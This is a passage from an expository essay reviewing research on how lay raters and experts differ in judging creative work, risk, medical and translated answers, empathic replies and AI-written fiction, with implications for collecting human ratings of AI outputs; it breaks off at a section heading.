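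None of these people needed to publish fiction to read stories as the writers do. The trainee elementary teachers weren't even English majors, though they had some experience of reading and grading pupils' work. That experience may have taught them what to look for in amateur stories, or people who want to teach may already read that way. The study didn't test the same people before and after they gained experience, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

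Baer and colleagues also drew 100 random panels of ten from the 106 students in the earlier study. The panels' ratings correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.56 on average, but the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. A researcher who had recruited just one of these panels could therefore have concluded that students judge fiction very poorly or quite well.

Film ratings show a similar gradient. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012), a review of research on who can judge creativity, describes a study in which 129 college students rated 680 films. The researchers compared the students' scores with professional critics' reviews and with scores from sites where the public rates films, such as IMDb. Many users of these sites are film enthusiasts, and some work in the industry.

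| Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Critics and rating-site users | 0.72 |
| Rating-site users and students | 0.65 |
| Critics and students | 0.43 |

Noise probably explains some of this pattern, since the critics were the most consistent group and the students the least. But if the critics' average had a reliability of 0.9, noise alone could lower the correlation with students to 0.43 only if the students' average had a reliability of about 0.2. Panels of only ten students reached 0.53 for short stories. The reliability for films could be as low as 0.2 if only a few students had seen each one. Otherwise, students and critics probably wanted somewhat different things. People also choose which films to watch, which complicates the comparison, because a horror film may get most of its scores from people who like horror.

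The kind of experience raters have also matters. Kaufman and Baer describe an early study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which artists, art teachers and psychologists rated collages by 22 girls. The art teachers' ratings correlated with the artists' at 0.65. The correlation was only 0.44 for the psychologists, who knew a good deal about children but had no training in art. With so few collages, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the other results.

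### Blur in photographs

In most of these studies, the researchers could only guess at what lay raters saw differently, but a study of image quality is an exception. In *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected crowd ratings of the quality of about 10,000 photographs, to train software to judge pictures. They checked the crowd's scores against those of 11 freelance photographers on 187 other images. All 11 photographers and at least 592 crowd raters rated each of these images, so the crowd's averages had very little noise.

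The crowd's average fell within the photographers' margin of error (two standard deviations) for 137 of the images (73%). Hosu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that crowd ratings are usable. But if the crowd had shared the photographers' standard exactly, we would expect about 178 images (95%) to fall within that margin.

Averaging more crowd raters quickly reduced the typical distance between the crowd's score and the photographers' score, but it levelled off at 11.35 points out of 100. Chance variation in who the 11 photographers were accounts for about 6.6 points. Because independent errors combine by their squares, that leaves a lasting difference between the groups of roughly √(11.35² − 6.63²), or nine points. The researchers had already rescaled the crowd's scores to match the photographers', so general leniency can't explain this difference.

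The researchers looked at the images behind the disagreement and found that 11 of the 27 that the crowd had marked too low had a shallow depth of field, with the subject sharp and much of the rest blurred. Photographers often do this deliberately to draw attention to a face or a flower. The crowd raters mostly treated the blur as damage, while the photographers saw it as a harmless artistic effect. This was a preliminary look, and the researchers don't report how many images with this kind of blur the two groups agreed on.

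Both groups could presumably see the blur but judged it differently. The crowd may not have known that the blur was intentional, in which case a sentence of explanation might have changed their scores. Or they may have known and still preferred a picture that was sharp all over. The instructions probably also contributed to the difference. The researchers asked crowd raters to judge "technical image quality" and listed lens blur among the defects to look for, so a rater who marked down a softly blurred background was following the instructions.

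The 73% probably overstates how closely an ordinary crowd would match the photographers. Raters had to answer test questions before and during the work, and the correct answers came from the photographers' scores. Anyone who got fewer than 70% right had to stop. Together with other checks, this reduced 2,302 participants to 1,459. Such a filter removes people who click at random, but also careful people whose taste differs too much from the photographers'. The disagreement over blur remained even among raters selected for agreeing with experts.

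### What people mean by "risk"

Unlike the photographers and the crowd, experts and lay people in research on risk may have been judging different things. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) argued that experts who call a technology risky mostly mean that it kills many people each year, while lay people use the word more broadly.

Slovic and other psychologists asked experts and lay people to rate the risk of various activities and technologies, 25 of which had technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The lay ratings were only moderately correlated with the estimates.

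According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article about this research, people also worry about how well anyone understands a hazard, whether it could wipe out a whole community or make a place uninhabitable, and whether it would harm future generations or affect some people more than others. When Slovic's group asked people to judge about 90 activities and technologies on concerns like these, each had a profile that a death count could not capture. Two hazards that kill the same number of people a year might deserve quite different risk ratings if one kills them one at a time and the other could kill them all at once.

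Slovic reported that when lay people were asked to estimate annual deaths from each hazard, their estimates were roughly in line with the technical ones. Their ratings of "risk" still depended more on other features, such as the potential for catastrophe, so ignorance of the death toll can't be the main reason their ratings differed from experts' ratings.

Later researchers were less sure that experts and the public differed. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe), only one earlier study had checked whose estimates were closer to the true death rates,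 and its experts were 15 people from various fields.

In the more recent of the nine studies, the problem was that the expert and lay groups often differed in age, sex, education and culture, which all affect how risky people think something is. If the experts in a study are mostly middle-aged men and the lay raters are mostly young women, the gap in their ratings could come from age, sex or expertise. Rowe and Wright showed that Slovic's contrast rested on less evidence than its fame suggested, though nine flawed studies can't establish that experts and lay people judge risk alike either.

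Their criticism also applies to studies outside risk, such as the haiku study. The students who rated the haiku averaged 21 years old, and the poets had publishing careers behind them. Some of the gap between their ratings may come from age or from reading habits that have little to do with knowing about poetry. The correction for attenuation can't separate these causes from expertise.

### Where the groups agree

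Lay raters sometimes match experts closely. In 2001 and 2002, NASA let amateur astronomers mark craters on photographs of Mars. Kaufman and Baer report that when NASA averaged the amateurs' positions, the results matched expert scientists' findings. Amateurs can quickly learn what a crater looks like, and everyone involved wants to find the right location. Most of the remaining error is noise, so averaging works very well.

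Agreement on matters of taste is harder to explain. In another of Amabile's studies, five well-educated people who weren't poets rated cinquains, a five-line form of poem that American children often write at school. Their ratings correlated with those of poets at 0.80, far above the 0.22 for science-fiction haiku. Amabile suggested that they agreed because the form is simple and most educated people know poems of this kind. Kaufman and Baer add that professional poets hardly ever write cinquains. The two groups may therefore have agreed partly because the poets had little special expertise in the form.

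Kaufman and colleagues also use familiarity to explain why students did better with stories than with poems, since far more people read fiction than poetry. That explanation fits the cinquain results too, but not the film results. Most students have probably watched more films than they have read short stories, yet their film ratings correlated with critics' ratings at only 0.43. Familiarity may help people notice more without bringing their preferences closer to those of critics.

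Agreement between lay people and experts also seems to depend on how specific the question is. In a second experiment, Baer and colleagues asked 15 professional engineers and 274 psychology students to rate pictures of mousetraps. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.79 on how well each trap would work, but at only 0.29 on how creative it was. First-year engineering students' creativity ratings correlated more strongly with the psychology students' (0.96) than with the engineers' (0.52), so a few months of an engineering degree had apparently not changed their idea of creativity. There were only five mousetraps, so any of these gaps between correlations could be due to chance. The pattern does resemble the findings on risk, where lay people could estimate deaths reasonably well but meant something else by the broader word "risk".

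A narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of student art in which scores from experts and interested non-experts were related for originality but not for craftsmanship. Craftsmanship is a fairly specific property, but it may take training to see. Lay and expert raters seem to agree when they understand the question in the same way and the lay raters can see the property being rated. Both conditions held for the craters, but one or both may have failed for the haiku.

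Kaufman and colleagues expect raters to agree more when the material ranges from very poor to very good. Their poems and stories were all ten-minute efforts by students, so the raters had to make fine distinctions. Adding some prize-winning stories would probably have raised the correlation between students and writers, even if nobody changed their standards. The correlations of 0.22 for poetry and 0.71 for fiction therefore depend partly on the samples, and they shouldn't be assumed to hold for AI answers. Two answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt often differ little in quality, so lay and expert raters may disagree more about them than about a good answer and a terrible one.

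## Do lay raters judge factual answers and advice differently from experts?

Lay raters can't see whether a medical claim is true the way amateur astronomers can see a crater in a photograph of Mars. If the ability to check matters as much as older research suggests, it should matter a great deal for factual answers. Researchers have compared lay and expert judgments of factual answers, machine translations, health advice and replies to people in distress. Lay raters often seem to miss factual errors, and the two groups often give different reasons for their choices. But when patients and doctors ranked the same recent AI answers, both groups had the same favorite.

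### Reasons for choosing an answer

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit forums such as "Explain Like I'm Five". In some pairs, Reddit users had written both answers. In others, one answer came from GPT-3, the family of models that came before ChatGPT. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and wrote a paragraph to justify their choice.

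Crowd raters had written the lay explanations for OpenAI while rating WebGPT, a model that searched the web and cited its sources. The researchers randomly sampled 50 explanations from each group, all comparing a model's answer with a person's, and coded the properties each one mentioned.

Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd raters 20 times. Experts based 12 of their choices on completeness, and crowd raters based six on it. Crowd raters based their choices on conciseness or specific details more often than experts did. Ease of understanding was the most common basis for a choice, and it was equally common in both groups.

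Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality and that lay raters focus on the surface of an answer. That may be true, but the counts of criteria each group mentioned are weak evidence for it, because the groups worked under very different conditions. They saw different questions and answers from different models. MultiPref, a later dataset, avoids this problem by having crowd and expert raters label the same pairs. The experts' explanations were also much longer, averaging 174 words to the crowd's 46, so they had far more room to mention each criterion. Per thousand words, crowd raters mentioned factuality about nine times and experts about four. The comparison therefore depends heavily on length, though these rates don't show that crowd raters cared more about facts, since people who write four times as much don't name four times as many criteria.

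The experts' form may have mattered even more. It included direct questions about whether either answer contained factual errors and whether either left part of the question unaddressed, but none about conciseness or specificity. Crowd raters with the same form might well have mentioned factuality more often. The numbers for completeness are also so small that the difference between 12 and 6 could easily be due to chance.

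Another result from the same paper doesn't depend on what the raters wrote. To predict people's choices automatically, the researchers tried a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matched 68% of the experts' choices, but only 52% and 57% of the crowd's in two sets of WebGPT comparisons. That fits the idea that these experts wanted completeness and the crowd wanted brevity, although the two groups judged different answers.

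If crowd raters do mention factuality less than experts, a count of reasons can't show whether they give it less weight or care about it but can't check it. One crowd rater complained that an answer called pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, the weakest kind, when its sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds. This rater cared about accuracy and checked it in the only way available, by reading the sources. An expert rater objected to an answer that said blood thinners break down clots, which they don't do. A crowd rater with no document about blood thinners would probably have missed that error, however much they cared about accuracy.

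### An experiment to separate checking from weights

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving lay raters the information that experts have. Lay raters would choose between two answers, one sound and one with a serious factual error, then choose again a few weeks later after being randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group would see the same pair unchanged, which measures noise. The second would see the error marked, with a one-sentence correction. The third would see an equally prominent note about something harmless in the same answer, such as a typo, because any mark might put people off.

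Invented results might look like this, for pairs on which 90% of experts pick the sound answer:

| Second viewing | Picked the sound answer at first | Picked it the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair unchanged | 40% | 41% |
| Harmless note | 40% | 45% |
| Error marked and corrected | 40% | 75% |

The correction raised the share of lay raters choosing the accurate answer from 45% to 75%, so most of their gap with experts came from not knowing about the error. The remaining 15 points need another explanation, which could be tested by asking everyone to rate each answer's accuracy after the second choice. Lay raters who agree that an answer is wrong and still prefer it must be giving more weight to something else, while those who still rate it as accurate didn't believe the correction. If the marked group had stayed at 45% and agreed that the answer was wrong, differences in how much weight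 raters give accuracy would explain nearly all of the gap.

Besides informing people, the correction might lead them to give accuracy more weight by reminding them that it matters. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving all three groups the same reminder.

Translation researchers already use something close to the marked condition. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), an AI system marked likely errors, and professional translators corrected the marks before scoring each translation. Researchers could give similar marks to lay raters if experts checked them first.

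The closest existing evidence on whether lay people can check answers comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments with 300 members of the public. Participants read medical answers, some from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Four physicians had already judged the model's answers for accuracy. Participants found the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. The researchers asked about validity directly, so the result can't be explained by participants giving accuracy little weight. They seem to have been unable to tell which advice was sound.

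This evidence is limited because some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been wrong. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe". In one of the experiments, participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, rating them 4.32 out of 5 on average, against 4.56 for the low-accuracy answers. Some of the doctors' replies were terse and badly punctuated, which may have lowered their validity ratings. Comparing the model's accurate and inaccurate answers would be a fairer test, because the same model wrote both in much the same style.

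### Professional translators and crowd raters

Machine translation offers a cleaner comparison than the Reddit answers because lay and expert raters scored the same texts on the same scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd raters and professional translators scored news translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The translations, from English into German and from Chinese into English, came from a 2020 competition and included several by people. The table shows two cases where the groups disagreed, with each translation's rank out of ten in brackets.

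| Languages | Translation | Crowd score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| English to German | Tohoku, a machine system | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| Chinese to English | Second human translation | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| Chinese to English | THUNLP, a machine system | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

Professional raters ranked every human translation above every machine system, but crowd raters didn't. The two groups' rankings agreed closely for English to German (a correlation of 0.94, calculated from the published ranks) but much less for Chinese to English (about 0.34).

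Noise probably explains part of the poor match for Chinese. The crowd's average scores for the ten translations differed by at most 0.28 points, and each sentence had only one crowd rating, compared with three from professionals, so some systems may have swapped ranks by chance. For German, the crowd distinguished the best translations from the worst, but less sharply than the professionals, whose scores covered a range four times as wide.

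Ratings of the human paraphrase suggest a more lasting difference. Its writers deliberately moved away from the wording and sentence structure of an existing translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. A reader can check a literal translation almost word by word, while a free one may look wrong to someone who isn't sure it kept the meaning. If so, the crowd's apparent preference reflects difficulty checking free translations rather than a taste for literal ones.

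A second panel of professionals marked every error and classified it by type and severity, using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Most of the serious errors were mistranslations, and ranking the systems on accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them on all errors. For German, the machine systems had 3.3 times the human translators' penalty for accuracy errors but only 2.1 times their penalty for fluency errors. A rater who noticed only how well the German read would have seen a smaller gap between the human and machine translations.

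Freitag and colleagues also found that the professionals' error marks correlated poorly with the competition's official ratings. The English-to-German result is weak evidence about lay raters, because the official raters for that language pair were researchers and translators.

Later work suggests that professional ratings are less reliable than they had seemed. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports low agreement among the trained professionals in Freitag's data on individual English-to-German passages, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21 for the 2020 competition and 0.23 for 2021. Averages over hundreds of passages can still rank systems well, but one professional's score for one passage is a weak basis for correcting a lay rater. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the reference annotations on which translation was better 75% of the time, but the annotator's error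 marks overlapped much less with the reference marks, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and extra marks) of 45.5 out of 100.

The rating form also seems to matter. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a simpler method in which raters mark errors as minor or major without classifying them, then give an overall score. Raters agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier ratings, than under MQM. They also worked 32% faster and needed no training in MQM's categories. Some of the advantage of Freitag's second panel may therefore have come from having to look for errors, which people who know both languages could also do without being professional translators.

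### Patients and doctors on the same answers

All of these answers and translations came from systems that are now old. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, July 2026) compared more recent ones. German patient organizations listed the 20 most important questions about each of four autoimmune diseases, including lupus. The researchers put all 80 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search, which answers many questions with an AI summary. Five patients with each disease and five rheumatologists, doctors who specialize in these diseases, then ranked the four answers without knowing which system produced them.

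The patients ranked Gemini first 59% of the time and the doctors 63%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The patients ranked Google last 55% of the time and the doctors 57%. Both Google figures include ten percentage points from questions that Google didn't answer, which the researchers automatically ranked last.

The groups agreed about the best system, but they may not have agreed about individual answers. The reliability of a single doctor's ratings was 0.11, and that of a single patient's was between 0.07 and 0.20. The average of five doctors' ratings had a reliability of only 0.38. Combining the rankings from 80 questions can produce a clear favorite even when each ranking is mostly noise or personal taste. A company choosing among the four chatbots could therefore probably ask either group. But the agreement about Gemini is little help in training a reward model, which requires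 knowing which answer to each question is better.

The patients also had an easier task than many lay raters. Doctors' average scores for medical correctness were between 1.2 and 2.0 for every system, on a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 is inadequate. With so few errors in the answers, being unable to catch them would have had little effect on the patients' ratings. Half of the patients had lived with their disease for more than four and a half years, and 85% scored high on a test of online health literacy, so they probably knew more about the subject than a typical crowd rater.

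Raters can also agree on which answer is better while disagreeing about which answers contain factual errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each preferred the physicians' answers almost every time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for their preferences but only 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. The beginner found errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Because there was only one rater at each level, these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their expertise. Still, a company that looked only at the preference labels would conclude that the beginner could replace the expert, which would be risky for answers that differ only in a dosage.

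Patients also distrust some chatbot answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. When a message called for a medical decision, the panel gave the chatbot's replies one of the two lowest ratings for trustworthiness 49% of the time, against 7% for physicians' replies. The ratings didn't differ significantly for questions about general patient education. The panel also found the chatbot's replies on medical decisions less complete, so these patients may have noticed missing information rather than errors. Missing information is a useful sign of a poor answer, but looking for it wouldn't help patients recognize a wrong answer that is complete and confident.

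### Advice for teenagers

People who ask for advice want more than correct facts. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) asked 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals to rate answers to young people's questions about mental health, say which answers they would recommend and explain why. Each person saw two questions, with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a professional at ung.no, a government advice service. The researchers removed most signs of who wrote each answer.

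| | Young people | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended ChatGPT's answers | 52% | 42% |
| Recommended the professionals' answers | 19% | 35% |
| Praised an answer as warm, supportive or validating | 50% | 81% |
| Complained about excess detail, difficult words or poor structure | 16% | 61% |
| Complained that an answer was too factual or lacked validation | 15% | 32% |

The difference in recommendations was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and neither were the differences between the two groups' ratings after correction for multiple tests. With only 31 professionals, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Young people rated ChatGPT's answers significantly higher than the professionals' answers for relevance and usefulness, while professionals showed no significant preference.

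The groups' reasons differed more clearly, and they reversed the pattern among Xu's raters, where experts seemed to want completeness and lay raters brevity. In this study, the professionals complained about too much detail, and only 6% of them praised ChatGPT's answers as comprehensive or explanatory, compared with 20% of the young people. Experts therefore don't always prefer longer answers. A historian judging an answer about a war may look for what is missing, while someone who advises teenagers may worry that an anxious 16-year-old won't read six paragraphs.

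The professionals were also judging on behalf of someone else, while the young people were judging advice for people like themselves. Two people with the same values could rate the same answer differently for that reason alone. Researchers could measure how much this affects ratings by asking the young people which answer would help a friend, or the professionals which answer they'd want themselves.

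The professionals' complaints should be read with some caution. They found more problems of nearly every kind, and 84% of them criticized at least one answer, compared with 49% of the young people. They may be more critical in general, or write more on forms. They also worked for the service that supplied the human answers, and a few of those answers still mentioned ung.no by name. Neither group rated accuracy. The ChatGPT answers dated from May 2023, so raters might respond differently to today's models.

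### What counts as empathy

Lay people and clinicians broadly agree that chatbots write empathic replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, found that AI replies usually equaled or beat physicians' replies for empathy, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or third parties. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found the same preference in a large online sample. It also found that people rated replies as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who had.

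Raters agree less when researchers ask about particular qualities of a reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People wrote all the replies. Three communication experts, all among the paper's authors, answered the same questions as crowd raters about each conversation. The questions came from four frameworks, each with its own set of 50 conversations.

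The table shows the average agreement for each framework, calculated from the researchers' figures for individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

| Framework | What raters judged | Two experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Empathy, relevance and fluency | 0.43 | 0.35 |
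| EPITOME | Warmth, interest in the person's experience, and understanding of it | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Perceived Empathy | Nine questions, such as how far a reply would make the person feel understood | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Lend an Ear | Three helpful behaviors, such as validating emotions, and three unhelpful ones, such as dismissing them | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Experts agreed most about visible behavior, such as giving practical advice or asking questions, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. Professionals in this area, including psychiatrists, can disagree considerably with each other, so their level of agreement limits what anyone could expect from crowd raters.

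The crowd fell well short of that limit on two frameworks, came closer on a third and reached it on EPITOME. The EPITOME raters had up to an hour of training with feedback and used a scale with only three points, either of which could have helped. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the researchers compared crowd ratings with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's rating.

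The most striking disagreement was over replies that the experts called dismissive. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations with such replies, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding in the reply. No two experts disagreed in that way. The share of individual crowd raters who made this judgment could be much lower than 48%. Conversations typically had three crowd raters, and if they judged independently, each would need to see validation or understanding only about 20% of the time to produce that figure. Lend an Ear also had only 50 conversations, and only some of them contained replies that the experts called dismissive.

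In one of these conversations, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". All three experts thought the reply neither encouraged the person to say more nor showed understanding. They called it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowd raters, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged them to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. Only the fourth agreed with the experts that it was dismissive.

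The raters judged one quality at a time, so they can't have disagreed because they weighted qualities differently. They either noticed different things or understood the question differently. For the experts, validating an emotion means acknowledging what this person feels. A lay reader may take "we all" to mean "you're not alone" and count that as validation. Careless reading could also explain some of the crowd's answers, particularly the claim that this reply encouraged the person to say more.

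Kumar and colleagues also tested language models on these questions. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communication* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts at judging empathy, where "better" means closer to the three experts' judgments. But the main model did poorly by this measure at spotting dismissive replies, with a kappa of 0.17.

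Medical evidence can settle who is right about a claim about coughs, but the person who received a supportive reply seems at least as good a judge of it as a communication expert. In the Perceived Empathy conversations, the people who had shared their troubles rated how far the reply made them feel understood, accepted or cared for. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs better (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Training a chatbot on the experts' labels might therefore produce replies that satisfy a framework but comfort people less.

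Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd matched the recipients because both groups scored generously. The recipients mostly chose scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, and the crowd raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kappa is sensitive to leniency, so two generous groups can match each other without agreeing on which replies were best. Comparing the two groups' rankings of the replies would show whether they agreed.

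A newer experiment suggests that lay people notice much of what experts look for. Participants in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reliably saw more empathy in replies that met expert criteria. Lay raters may therefore rank supportive replies much as experts do, even if they score them more generously.

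## Why do lay readers and trained writers disagree about AI prose?

A lay rater may prefer a wrong medical answer only because they can't check it. Fiction has few facts to check, so noise and different criteria are the more obvious explanations when lay readers and trained writers disagree about a story. In the largest study of this disagreement, both groups judged the same texts, which makes it easier to tell noise from different criteria.

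### Twenty-eight writers and 516 general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content.

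Readers then saw a human excerpt beside an AI excerpt with the same content, without knowing which was which, and picked the better-written one. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, though never their own work. So did 19 general readers recruited on the online platform Prolific, who had college degrees but no training in creative writing. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The last row is for a version of GPT-4o with extra training, described below.

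| AI excerpts | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-4o trained on one author's works | 58% | 70% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that an AI excerpt won by the odds that a human excerpt won. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 means a preference for AI. For trained readers, the odds were 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37, for AI excerpts and 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, for human excerpts, so the ratio was about 0.14. The paper gives 0.13 because it averages the three models' results on a logarithmic scale. The general readers' ratio was 1.82.

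The trained readers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one, although the paper describes their odds ratios as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing. The odds ratios look more extreme because they count every choice twice, as a win for one excerpt and a loss for the other.

### Could noise explain the gap?

Trained readers agreed moderately with one another about quality (kappa = 0.41), while agreement among general readers was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08). This low agreement could mean that the general readers were guessing and had no real preference.

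Chakrabarty and colleagues think general readers had a standard of their own, and the data support them. If general readers had shared the trained readers' standard but often clicked at random, they would have chosen AI between 27% of the time, the trained readers' rate, and 50%, because random clicks move a group's rate towards 50% but not past it. Instead, they chose AI 57% of the time over nearly 3,000 judgments, and the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio was 1.53 to 2.15, which excludes 1. They also chose GPT-4o's excerpts more often than Gemini's, which wouldn't be expected if they were only guessing. Trained readers disliked both equally.

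Readers can share an overall preference and still have a low kappa, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected from that preference alone. If the researchers coded each choice as "AI" or "human", two general readers would agree on about 51% of pairs by chance, given their slight lean towards AI. A kappa of 0.08 corresponds to agreement on about 55%. General readers therefore agreed little more than chance would predict about *which* AI excerpts were better than their human rivals, but the low kappa is weak evidence of whether they liked AI prose overall.

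General readers' preference for AI prose was slight, though, and most of the variation in their choices came from noise or personal taste. Separating the two would require the same readers to rate the same pairs again. Some of the variation probably came from careless reading. Two 450-word excerpts take three or four minutes to read, but the researchers' minimum time excluded only people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. Quiz takers aren't a random sample, but their preference was similarly slight.

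A stricter test would use the correction for attenuation. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one reader's reliability, the average of 19 general readers has a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three trained readers. If the two groups had the same standard, their verdicts on individual pairs should correlate at about 0.65. The researchers have published the individual judgments, so anyone could check how far the actual correlation falls below that.

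The result for style is more ambiguous. In a separate task, readers saw the original author's passage and picked the excerpt that came closer to its voice. Trained readers chose the AI excerpt 29% of the time and general readers 51%. We would expect a result this close to 50% if general readers mostly couldn't tell which imitation was better. They did detect some differences, since they chose Gemini's imitations only 46% of the time. But this gap between the groups, unlike the one for quality, could come largely from noise and general readers' weaker ability to recognize a style.

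### Clichés and a reversal

The trained readers' comments on one pair of stories suggest what put them off. Both stories described a man who comes out to his family, friends and coworkers by email. GPT-4o's version compared the weeks afterwards to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them singled out that comparison. Two also complained that the ending explained what the story had already shown.

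The researchers measured one such fault, clichés, as a share of each excerpt's words. Claude listed candidate phrases, and two of the researchers kept those that both considered clichés. Readers were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, scored as likely to be AI-written. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, found that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and readers' choices.

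Pangram detected 97% of these AI excerpts and never flagged a human one, so its score is nearly equivalent to a label of whether AI or a human wrote the text. Clichés therefore explain roughly a sixth of the penalty on AI writing, and adding two other measures of style raises the share to about a quarter. Some of the rest may come from faults like the spaghetti noodle, which is awkward without being a stock phrase. The analysis is also correlational, so texts with many clichés may have had other weaknesses that readers minded more.

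Even the part of the disagreement due to clichés is ambiguous in the same way as the students' haiku ratings. General readers may not recognize a phrase as worn out, or they may recognize it and not mind. Marking the clichés for some readers but not others would help show which explanation is right.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They cut each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from its description. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

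Trained readers now preferred the AI's excerpts, choosing them 58% of the time for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and 74% of the time for style. They also agreed with one another more about quality (kappa 0.67), so the 58% wasn't the result of guessing. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new excerpts, and clichés no longer explained a significant part of readers' choices.

The trained readers were the same people as before, so the simplest explanation is that the prose changed and their criteria didn't. If so, they disliked a particular style that the 2024 models produced by default and later models may not use. Saying that experts prefer human writing would then be misleading. Despite the number of judgments, the evidence for the reversal is narrow because it comes from only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in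 the AI excerpts before the judging, which may have made readers more likely to prefer them.

General readers liked the fine-tuned excerpts even more than trained readers did, choosing them 70% of the time for quality (an odds ratio of 5.42) and 80% for style. The gap between the groups on quality shrank from 30 percentage points to 12 but remained statistically significant (p < 0.0001), as did the smaller gap on style (p = 0.021). Noise can't easily explain the remaining gaps, because random clicks should have left general readers, the noisier group, closer to 50% than trained readers, and they were further away.

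An earlier version of the paper, with 131 general readers, found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning and reported that their preferences converged. The difference appeared when the researchers increased the number of general readers to 516.

The remaining gap may also reflect the trained readers' shared background. They had written the human excerpts themselves, so each was judging work by people with similar training. If American writing programs teach a common taste, these readers would tend to prefer their colleagues' prose to the AI's. Editors, critics or novelists without a degree from such a program might have chosen differently.

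### The reasons readers gave

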